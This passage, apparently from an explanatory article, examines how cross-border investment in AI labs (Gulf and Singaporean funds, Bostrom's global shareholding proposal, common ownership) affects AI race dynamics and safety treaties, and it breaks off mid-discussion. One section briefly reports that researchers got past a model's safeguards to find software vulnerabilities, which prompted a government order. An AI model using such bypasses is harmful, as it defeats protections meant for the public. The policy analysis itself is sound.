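# Financial entanglement and international AI safety agreements: when cross-border investment helps and when it hinders

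## What financial entanglement is, and who holds stakes in whose AI

Financial entanglement in artificial intelligence (AI) means that actors in one country would lose money if something harmed, cut off or restricted AI firms or facilities in another. It grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. State-owned funds from the Persian Gulf and Singapore bought shares in frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and American technology companies joined in building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Over the same years, researchers proposed safety agreements, in which states would commit to reducing the risks of advanced AI. The weakest form is a joint declaration, and the strongest is a set of verified limits on development. There are two rival views on whether cross-border investment makes such agreements more or less likely.

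One way to define financial entanglement is as a mutual stake, in which investors in each of two countries own part of the other's AI industry. An attack, an embargo or the collapse of a treaty that harms either country's AI sector then costs both countries money. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to keep relations working and can see that the other does too, which makes the other's promises easier to believe.

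The other answer is capture, which means that a public decision favours the interests of those it ought to constrain. Shares in an AI lab are worth more when the lab grows, and a limit on training or chips would slow its growth. Shareholders therefore have a reason to oppose limits, and more so the more they invest. A private investor who wants to stop a treaty has to lobby a government, but a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by a state) hardly needs to, because the government that would sign the treaty is also the shareholder that would lose money.

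Both arguments can be sound, because the definition covers different kinds of loss. A fund that owns part of a data centre loses money if a missile hits the building, so it has a reason to support peace. But it also has a reason to oppose a treaty that forbids what the tenants want to do there, because that would lose it money too. The same holding could help with one goal and hurt another, so it matters whether the goal is less conflict between states, less racing between developers, or an agreement that limits AI development, which people often conflate.

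### Shares, buildings, loans and chip sales

A share gives its holder a claim on profit and usually a vote, but the vote may bring little control. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, describes such an arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before listing on the Nasdaq exchange. Each Class A share carries one vote, and Class N shares, which belong mainly to strategic business partners, carry none. A company whose members are the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder business, so it could outvote an investor who owned every Class A share. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

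Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, have no ordinary vote. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) takes those two figures from a later version of the filing. Both companies hold Class N shares, and together they have a claim on more than a quarter of the company's value. Anthropic describes the structure as novel, so other labs may well be easier to influence. Where votes are this weak, a foreign fund cannot order a lab to race or to slow down. But it still loses money if a treaty lowers the share price, so its natural route of influence is through its own government or the lab's.

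Shares can also give investors information about a company. Investors in a private company often negotiate for regular financial statements, and sometimes for a board seat or the right to observe board meetings. Once the company lists, ordinary shareholders get the same public filings as everyone else. An ordinary share does not entitle its holder to see a model's internal parameters or safety test results, or to reserve time on the lab's compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

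The owner of a data centre collects rent and controls a physical site, which the host state can tax, inspect or cut off from power. The best-known example outside the United States is Stargate UAE. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) describes it as a one-gigawatt cluster within an Abu Dhabi campus that is due to reach five gigawatts. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is developing the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank at a cost of around $30 billion. The first 200 megawatts were due to start before the end of 2026, and the first shipment of Nvidia chips arrived in May. Who may use the machines depends on leases, American export controls (government limits on selling listed goods abroad) and the conditions that Washington attaches to chip sales in the Gulf, rather than on who owns the site. Because a data centre cannot be moved, its owner is more exposed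 to war or embargo than a shareholder, who can sell.

A lender receives interest and, if the borrower fails, has a claim ahead of the shareholders. Loan contracts often require the borrower to report on its finances and keep its debts below a ceiling. If a lab overtakes its rivals and triples in value, the lender still receives only the sum in the contract. Lenders therefore probably care less than shareholders about who wins a race, but about as much as shareholders about a limit that would leave data centres empty. Debt can also replace shares. Under Google's agreement to buy $10 billion of Anthropic stock, a note will cover any part of the sum that would take Google past an agreed ownership threshold.

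A company that sells chips to an AI lab earns revenue but gains no claim on the lab, yet its exposure can be enormous. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cited a July report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments. A treaty that capped compute would affect those orders before it affected anyone's dividends. Chip sellers also learn something about how much computing power a customer is building, though not what the customer does with it.

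In practice, these forms overlap. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, the investors included the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. In its filing, the company wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Counting only shareholdings would understate how much such firms stand to lose.

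### When a tie gives leverage, and when it restrains

Most later work on economic ties relies on the distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability that the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). *Sensitivity* is how quickly and heavily a change in one country imposes costs on another before anyone has altered policy. *Vulnerability* is the cost that remains after the affected country has done what it can to adjust. In their example, two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to a rise in its price, but if one can switch to domestic energy at moderate expense, it is much less vulnerable. Leverage comes from vulnerability. When one side could cut a tie at much lower cost than the other, a situation called asymmetric dependence, it can threaten to do so.

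The distinction matters because reports of AI deals nearly always measure sensitivity. A fall in AI share prices hurts every holder the same day. Whether a financial tie gives anyone power depends on how easily the other side could replace it. Anthropic's announcement of its May round named some thirty investors, and the company could probably have replaced any one of them. A Gulf state that has built a campus around Nvidia's chips would find it harder to replace the chips. On that comparison, the United States has more leverage over Abu Dhabi than Abu Dhabi has over Anthropic, however much Abu Dhabi invests.

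Nye later gave "entanglement" a more specific meaning in "Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace" (2017), which lists four ways to dissuade a state from attacking: the threat of punishment, defences good enough to deny it success, norms that make the attack shameful, and entanglement. Entanglement here means interdependence that causes a successful attack to harm the attacker as well as the victim. It can work even if the defences fail and nobody retaliates. China, for example, would damage its own economy by crippling American finance. Entanglement does less to restrain a country like North Korea, which has few such ties.

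Nye's mechanism has two limits when applied to AI safety. It restrains a state from destroying something it profits from, but a limit on AI development asks a state to give up some of that profit voluntarily, and entanglement gives it no reason to do so. The mechanism also works only if the loss affects whoever makes the decision. It clearly does in Abu Dhabi, where Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs MGX, the emirate's main AI investment firm, and is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother, as Dina (2026) noted in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. In the United States, shareholders' losses affect the president more slowly, through channels such as markets, donors and tax receipts.

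### The ladder of safety agreements

How much a holder would lose also depends on the kind of agreement being considered. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing initiatives and proposals for stronger ones, which together can be ordered from weak to strong.

The lowest level of international AI agreement is a declaration of principle, such as the AI Principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The next level is a code of conduct, which describes what companies should do but is voluntary. The G7 countries issued one in 2023 under the name of the Hiroshima Process. The third level is shared evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 had contributions from 33 countries, and several governments have founded AI safety institutes that test models. The fourth level is an incident channel,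 a standing line on which governments would warn one another of AI accidents or attacks, like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. None of the international initiatives that Scholefield and colleagues list is such a channel. The fifth level is a binding treaty with general duties. The existing example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how capable a model may be.

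The top rung, verified limits on development, exists only in proposals. Most of them start from training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors might be able to find and count them. The proposed thresholds for international oversight range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, so any frontier lab would far exceed most of these thresholds. Because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, the proposals also call for revising the thresholds regularly.

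Proposals differ on what should happen to models above a compute threshold. Tolga Bilge's would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would prohibit models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would require audits of models above a threshold and of their developers' security and management. It would also let a network of safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

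AI safety agreements differ sharply in how much they cost investors. A declaration costs a shareholder nothing. An incident channel might even protect the investment, because it lowers the odds that an accident turns into a confrontation. An audit takes some time and money. A prohibition above a compute threshold threatens the investment directly, since much of the new capital has gone into buying compute. An investor's support for a declaration is therefore not good evidence that they would accept a cap. The mutual-stake argument is most plausible for the weakest agreements, and the capture argument is most plausible for the strictest.

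### The holdings in late 2026

MGX has the widest spread of holdings. G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala set it up in 2024, and by February 2026 it was heading toward its target of more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its first fund closed in the summer at $49 billion. Some of that money came from foreign pension funds and other large institutions, so a loss at MGX would no longer fall on Abu Dhabi alone.

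MGX already had a stake in Anthropic when it co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, which valued the company at $380 billion. It joined the May round at $965 billion and bought more shares at the stock market listing in November. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reported that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of November 19, citing an MGX spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg. That is roughly 2% of the May valuation, which would fit a holding of a few per cent. In The National (2026), MGX welcomed Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". MGX also welcomed more compute and more products in the same statement and made no commitments, so the statement is weak evidence that the firm would accept a limit.

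Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but then changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). This suggests that a lab's need for capital can change its position before any investor asks for anything.

MGX also owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) announced a further "major investment" by MGX in the round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led that round of up to $40 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion. MGX co-led that round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to the UAE's state news agency in Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

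The UAE's part in OpenAI's latest round is less certain. Deutscher wrote that investors wired $11 billion on November 6 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that up to $9 billion more might follow. Bloomberg's sources did not name the investors. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) reported that backers from the UAE were expected to anchor the round. Now Finance's *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* (2026), citing the Hong Kong Economic Journal, reported that a UAE group including MGX had promised billions of dollars and would be the largest investor. SoftBank and the American fund Coatue were discussing a few hundred million dollars each. These are press reports, and the ranking could be wrong.

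If they are right, OpenAI depends on Abu Dhabi more than Anthropic does. According to the same Hong Kong report, OpenAI first sought as much as $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, then cut the target by at least a third. A company that cannot fill a round at its asking price has fewer substitutes for its biggest backer, which makes it vulnerable, not merely sensitive, in Keohane and Nye's terms. The money arrived alongside a commercial partnership. According to the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined UAE officials at an Abu Dhabi energy conference to announce a plan to apply the company's technology to energy production.

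MGX also owns part of a third American lab, Elon Musk's xAI. It joined xAI's $20 billion funding round just before xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. MGX now has stakes in three of the leading American labs, and economists call this kind of shareholding in competing firms common ownership. MGX also has a stake in both a supplier and its customer, because SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

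Other Gulf investors invested in xAI. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, put in $3 billion, and its holding became SpaceX shares. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and the Oman Investment Authority had joined an earlier funding round in December 2024.

MGX's holdings in compute reach beyond the Gulf. MGX and its partners bought the American operator Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX also announced plans with the public investment bank Bpifrance and the French lab Mistral for a data center campus in France of up to three gigawatts. Mistral will have priority access to the machines, so in this case the lab holds the right to compute rather than the foreign investor.

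Anthropic has several state-backed shareholders besides MGX. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, co-led the May round, and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, took part. The QIA also joined, as the headline of Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* states, though Anthropic's announcement does not mention it. For most of these investors, the size of the whole round is public but not how much each invested, so the $65 billion total is not a measure of Singapore's exposure. American firms led the round, and $15 billion of it was money that large cloud companies had already promised.

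Gulf money has also gone into Chinese labs, in far smaller amounts. Huxiu's *中东土豪，扫货AI* (2026) describes the main deals. Prosperity7, a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested 213 million yuan (about $30 million) in the Beijing lab Zhipu in 2024, for a stake of around 1.2%. By September 2026 the stake was worth about 17 times as much. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, invested $65 million in the stock market listing of MiniMax, a Shanghai lab. HUMAIN's single investment in xAI was more than forty times that size. HUMAIN also built its Arabic-language model on MiniMax's openly released M3, and this technical tie may matter more than the financial one.

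### Third countries in the middle

Much of this capital comes from third countries, especially the Gulf monarchies, and most of it is in minority stakes. Sovereign wealth funds invested about $66 billion in AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Global SWF cited by Huxiu. Gulf funds accounted for 43% of that, or some $28 billion, which is less than a quarter of what OpenAI alone raised in March 2026.

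The United States and the UAE come closest to holding stakes in each other's AI. Abu Dhabi owns shares in American labs and data centres, and American companies have equipment, contracts and reputations tied up in the Abu Dhabi campus. Both sides would lose if relations broke down. But the two governments are already close partners, so it is hard to say how much extra restraint the investment adds.

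The United States and China, the two countries whose labs matter most to any limit on frontier development, have little direct ownership in each other's labs. Rules on both sides restrict investment between them, and no Chinese firm appears among the investors that Anthropic named in May. Stock market listings allow some small cross-border holdings. The larger link is indirect, through the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which each have state-backed money in both American and Chinese labs and would lose if either country's AI sector were harmed. These investments give the two Gulf states a reason to want calm between Washington and Beijing, but give the US and China hardly any financial stake in each other's labs.

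## How a share in a rival's success changes the incentive to race

The United States and China own hardly any of each other's AI labs, so nobody has seen how two AI powers would race if each held a large share in the other's success. A mathematical model can show what such shares would do in principle. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard one, in which every team can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

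### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

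The maximum μ reflects how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is large, teams usually differ widely in ability, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able and the most reckless one wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

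In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem would be. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a value of s that no team would want to change if the others kept to it.

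Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so taking the win from a rival is worth the difference, se. The benefit of cutting the corner is therefore εse/μ. The cost arises in the races that the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. In those races a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

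s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

When μ = 1 and enmity (e) is 1, the risk of disaster is 0.50 with two teams and 0.80 with five. With two teams, lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero. Enmity therefore has a powerful effect in this model, and advocates of cross-border shareholding hope that a team will mind losing less if it owns part of its rival.

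Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if each team knows its own capability, or if all of them know everyone's. Knowing it is weak gives a team more reason to gamble, and a leader has more reason to hurry when it knows its rival is close. An investment that included detailed technical knowledge of a rival could therefore offset some of the reduction in risk from the shares. Ordinary shares give no right to such knowledge, so this effect is probably small.

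### Adding shares to the model

Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, such as sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects, but their model has no shareholders. The following extension is only an illustration and does not come from their paper.

Two teams each own a share k of the other. Only a fraction f of the prize is money. The rest is military strength, security or prestige, which a company cannot pay out as a dividend. The winner gives up a share k of the money, so its own success is worth W = 1 − kf. The loser receives that share, so its rival's success is worth L = 1 − e + kf to it.

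The earlier reasoning still applies, with W in place of 1 and L in place of 1 − e. Lowering safety by ε now brings a benefit of εs(W − L)/μ and a cost of εW/2. Setting them equal gives:

s = μW/(2(W − L))

Again, s cannot exceed 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is as follows.

| Share each team owns in the other | All of the prize is money (f = 1) | Half is money (f = 0.5) | A fifth is money (f = 0.2) |
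|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

If the prize is all money, swapping a quarter of each company halves the risk. If only a fifth of the prize is money, the same swap reduces the risk only from 0.50 to 0.47, and even swapping half of each company reduces it only to 0.44.

Shares also give each team less reason to be careful with its own project, which limits their benefit. When the prize is all money and each team owns a quarter of the other, the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 1 to 0.5. That change alone would have the same effect as halving enmity, and the risk would fall to zero. But each team has also given away a quarter of its own success, so the winning team loses 0.75 instead of 1 in a disaster, and the risk only falls to 0.25.

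Holdings in one direction reduce the risk much less than mutual holdings. Suppose team A owns a quarter of team B, B owns none of A, and the prize is all money. A now gets something if B wins, so it has reason to take more precautions. B gets nothing if A wins. Selling a quarter of its success reduces B's gain from winning and its loss in a disaster by the same proportion, so the sale alone gives B no reason to change its behaviour. B becomes a little more careful only because A has slowed down, which improves B's chances of winning and leaves it with more to lose. In equilibrium, A chooses a safety level of 0.62, B chooses 0.57, and the overall risk is 0.41.

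A share therefore mainly restrains the team that owns it, not the team that sold it. Most cross-border holdings in 2026 run from Gulf and Singaporean funds into American labs. In this model, such holdings would make the Gulf states less eager to race against the United States with labs of their own, but would do little to slow the American labs. To calm a race between the United States and China, each country would need a large stake in the other's labs.

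The effect of holding a share in a rival depends heavily on how much of the prize is money, which nobody has measured. Money might be most of the prize in a race between two companies, but it is probably a small part of it between two governments. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a widespread belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as capable humans at most mental tasks, could dominate the world. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. A government that thinks this way would be unlikely to accept second place in return for a dividend. But Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet seem bent on a race to superintelligence. If they are right,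 hostility may be lower than American rhetoric implies, and the danger would be smaller with or without shares.

The model also assumes that the race has a finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers. Either would weaken the pressure to cut corners. They list five conditions that help developers cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company whose rivals do not reciprocate, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Mutual shares would increase the gains from cooperating and reduce the losses from being cheated, since the victim would own part of the company that cheated. They would not create trust, and the scheme needs some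 trust because a share in a rival is worth something only if the rival will pay. If each team in the illustration saw an even chance that the winner would honour its rival's shares, a 25% stake would count as 12.5%, and the risk with an all-money prize would be 0.42 instead of 0.25.

### Bostrom's proposal for worldwide shareholding

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that the companies leading AI development be open to investors worldwide, including those from rival powers. Governments would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He sees this as an interim arrangement for the period before superintelligence, and thinks the present system is already fairly close to it.

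The proposal has two versions, one with several competing companies and one with a single leader. Bostrom describes the second in more detail, using an imaginary American firm called AGI Corp. Private individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds in many countries would buy its shares. Governments could help it gain a long lead, for instance by subsidizing it or restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. The United States could also waive its competition laws to let AGI Corp buy rivals. In the race model, these purchases would reduce n, which lowers the risk even if enmity stays the same.

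AGI Corp would have several classes of share, all with a claim on profits but with different voting rights. In Bostrom's example, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A. The company could reserve Classes B and C for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give some Class C shares to its founders. Bostrom suggests that the United States could also use the right to buy Class C shares to persuade other countries to join such a framework or to restrict their own chip exports. Foreign governments would thus gain influence over the company partly by accepting safety rules.

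The limit on any single country's holding would be high, perhaps 20%. If two countries each owned 20% of the other's leading lab, the risk in the illustration above would be 0.33 if the prize were all money and 0.48 if money were a fifth of it. But in the single-company version, foreigners would buy into an American company, and nothing would require Americans to buy into a Chinese one.

Much of the proposal is about protecting shareholders from expropriation, because any government would be tempted to seize a company that made enormous profits and mattered to national security. Bostrom suggests public pledges, laws and treaties against nationalisation and punitive taxes. The company could also hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and build many of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its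 word. In a more exotic scheme, several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and American data centres would run only while enough of those countries sent regular signed messages. Several countries would have to act together to stop the data centres. Shared ownership would also help protect the company, because powerful people in many countries, including the United States, would lose money if a government confiscated it.

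Bostrom also argues that the plan is fairer than a national project. A nationalised American project would limit ownership to Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 means that one person owns everything. An American national project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. Both distributions are extremely unequal, so the advantage is modest.

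Bostrom thinks that heavy investment in American companies might reduce the urgency or size of rival states' AI programs, but that it is "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AI efforts". Even if rivals trusted the United States to respect their shares, they might still build their own AI for fear that Washington might one day refuse to sell them its best systems. They might stop altogether only in unusual circumstances, for example if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of extinction. This view fits the model with a small f, in which shares help slightly because money is a small part of what governments want.

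Critics doubt that governments can credibly promise to protect foreign shareholders. The United States could repeal a law against nationalisation in an emergency, which is when shareholders would need it most. China limits foreign ownership and exerts a lot of control over its own companies, so American investors could not expect equivalent protection there. This is a problem because the danger falls most when investors in each country own shares in the other's companies.

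Critics also object that the plan would reward the founders and early investors of AI labs, whom they blame for increasing the danger by starting the race. The prospect of safe and enormous profits could draw more people and money into the race. Bostrom's framework would allow ordinary taxes but not punitive ones that might remove this incentive. Some critics also fear that the interim arrangement would become permanent, because a company with influential shareholders in every capital would be very hard to reform. Those shareholders would also have a reason to avoid a pause in development, although the host government could still legally order one.

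Another drawback of new shares is that they finance the race. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, the company planned to offer 825 million shares to the public. About 801 million of them were new, so 97% of the money would go to Anthropic and 3% to existing shareholders. A foreign fund that wanted a stake in a rival's success without speeding the rival up would do better to buy shares from another investor.

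### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government did roughly what Bostrom had expected rival powers to fear. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models, the government ordered the company to block every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

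The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the danger, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same vulnerabilities.

The restrictions ended in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of June 26 that removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to approved organisations. DW reported that these were a small group of American cybersecurity firms. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government early access to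 its most capable models, report serious flaws quickly and set aside computing power for government testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

The order came about two weeks after Anthropic announced its $65 billion round, but the money from GIC, Temasek and MGX did not exempt Singapore or the UAE from it. When Mythos 5 began to return, American organisations got it first, regardless of who owned shares. Anthropic's account of the settlement describes talks with the US government and work with American technology companies, but mentions no role for foreign shareholders. They may have lobbied in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

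But the government confiscated no shares and forced nobody to sell, and MGX still had its large paper gain in November. Foreign shareholders could therefore secure a share of the money, even in a serious dispute over national security, but not use of the technology. In terms of the illustration, their shares paid out on f and gave them nothing from the rest of the prize. A state that wants advanced AI for its own defence would reasonably conclude that it needs its own models or a supplier that Washington cannot command.

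The episode is a fairly mild test because it was short, the main foreign investors come from countries friendly to the United States, and American customers lost access too. An order that cut off only foreigners would have cost Anthropic less and might have lasted longer. A conflict with China would put far more strain on property rights.

Bostrom's safeguards would have made little difference in June. Data centres abroad would not have helped, because the order applied to foreign users wherever they were, and Anthropic, as an American company, had to obey it. A foreign government could have seized machines on its territory, but that would have been an extreme response to a 19-day suspension. The cryptographic keys might have given other countries some leverage, but it is hard to see why the US government would agree to them.

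Voting rights would not have helped much either, since the co-founders' special share outvotes all the others. However, if most of the co-founders cannot agree, their share follows the split among the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Bostrom's plan also gives founders extra votes but, unlike Anthropic's structure, offers extra votes to citizens of countries that accept safety rules. The two are closer on charitable ownership. Bostrom hopes that organisations working for humanity as a whole will own a good part of AGI Corp, and Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares in a public benefit fund.

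### Investors who own several rivals

Labs can also have a common owner without owning shares in each other. MGX, which has stakes in three American labs, is the clearest example. An investor with equal stakes in two labs earns the same whichever wins, so in the race model it would want both to choose complete safety. It may not be able to get them to do so, and economists have studied whether common owners have this kind of influence in other industries.

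The best-known study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, examines American airlines. A few large asset managers own shares in most of the big carriers. The economists followed individual routes over time, using a measure of market concentration that counts two airlines as less than fully separate if the same investors own both. Fares rose when common ownership on a route rose, and the economists estimated that average fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. To check that ownership was the cause, they also looked at changes that followed the asset manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a competitor, Barclays Global Investors, a deal that had nothing to do with conditions on particular air routes.

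*Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), by Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone, disputed the result. The concentration measure combines data on who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers. Market shares and fares can move together for many reasons, such as a change in demand. When the three economists separated the components, they found that market shares, not ownership, produced the link with fares. In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021), Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson tested whether cereal makers set prices as if they cared about their shareholders' other holdings. They found that the prices fitted ordinary competition better.

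The evidence on prices is therefore weak, and fares are a poor guide to how fast a lab will train its next model. Drug development is a closer comparison, because companies there race to be first with a risky product. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), by Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor, found that venture capital firms with stakes in competing pharmaceutical start-ups held back projects at the start-up that was behind, withheld money from it or steered it towards other research. An AI investor who did the same would reduce the number of serious racers, which in the model lowers the risk.

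Venture capital firms, however, often have board seats and large stakes in small companies that depend on them for their next funding round. MGX's small stake in Anthropic probably doesn't give it that kind of influence, though it may have more at OpenAI, which seems to rely more on Emirati money. Yet MGX has been investing more in all three labs and has not visibly slowed any of them.

No comparable statistical study of frontier labs seems to exist. The closest evidence is Amazon's part in the June order. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, and that more than half of Amazon's record quarterly profit came from Anthropic. According to press reports, Amazon's researchers still took the flaw in Fable 5 to the White House, though some reports say they told Anthropic first.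 Amazon may have been worried about the flaw, but it also sells competing models, and analysts Roytburg interviewed suspected that it did not mind seeing a rival in trouble. Whatever the motive, a very large financial interest did not stop Amazon from reporting a problem that took Anthropic's best products offline. Amazon's shares carried no ordinary vote, so it had more effect on Anthropic's safeguards by going to the government than it could have had as a shareholder.

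## Whether investment across borders makes conflict less likely

Shares in a rival might make governments less willing to fight each other, even if they do little to slow a race between AI labs. The large AI investments are too recent to show whether they do, but political scientists and economists have studied the effect of trade on war for decades, and the effect of investment somewhat less. Most find that countries with close economic ties fight less often. They disagree about the reason, and not every possible reason would apply to a stake in a foreign AI lab.

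One explanation is *opportunity cost*, what a country gives up by choosing war over peace. If fighting would end profitable trade or destroy investments, a government should be less willing to risk it. Another is *costly signalling*. A government that accepts losses in its own markets during a dispute shows how much it cares about the outcome, and its opponent may then compromise before either side uses force.

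### Why states fight when both would lose

The signalling explanation relies on James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason governments fail to find it, Fearon argues, is that each knows things about its own strength and determination that its opponent does not, and has a reason to exaggerate both.

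*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) illustrates this with two countries, A and B, competing for $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them $20, so war is worth $30 to either side. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. But suppose B's cost of fighting could be anything from $0 to $40, and only B knows it. B will say its cost is low whatever the truth, so A learns nothing from B's statements. If A offers $30, B accepts if its cost is above $20 and fights if it is below.

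Suppose the two countries also have trade worth $10 to each, which would end if they fought. Gartzke and colleagues argue that this does not make war less likely, because A knows that B has more to lose and reduces its offer to $20. The offer and the trade together are still worth $30 to B, so B fights in the same cases as before. On this view, opportunity cost prevents only minor clashes, in which the economic loss would be larger than anything a country could win. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, also doubts that the fear of losing trade deters conflict, since whatever makes one side more reluctant to fight can make the other side bolder.

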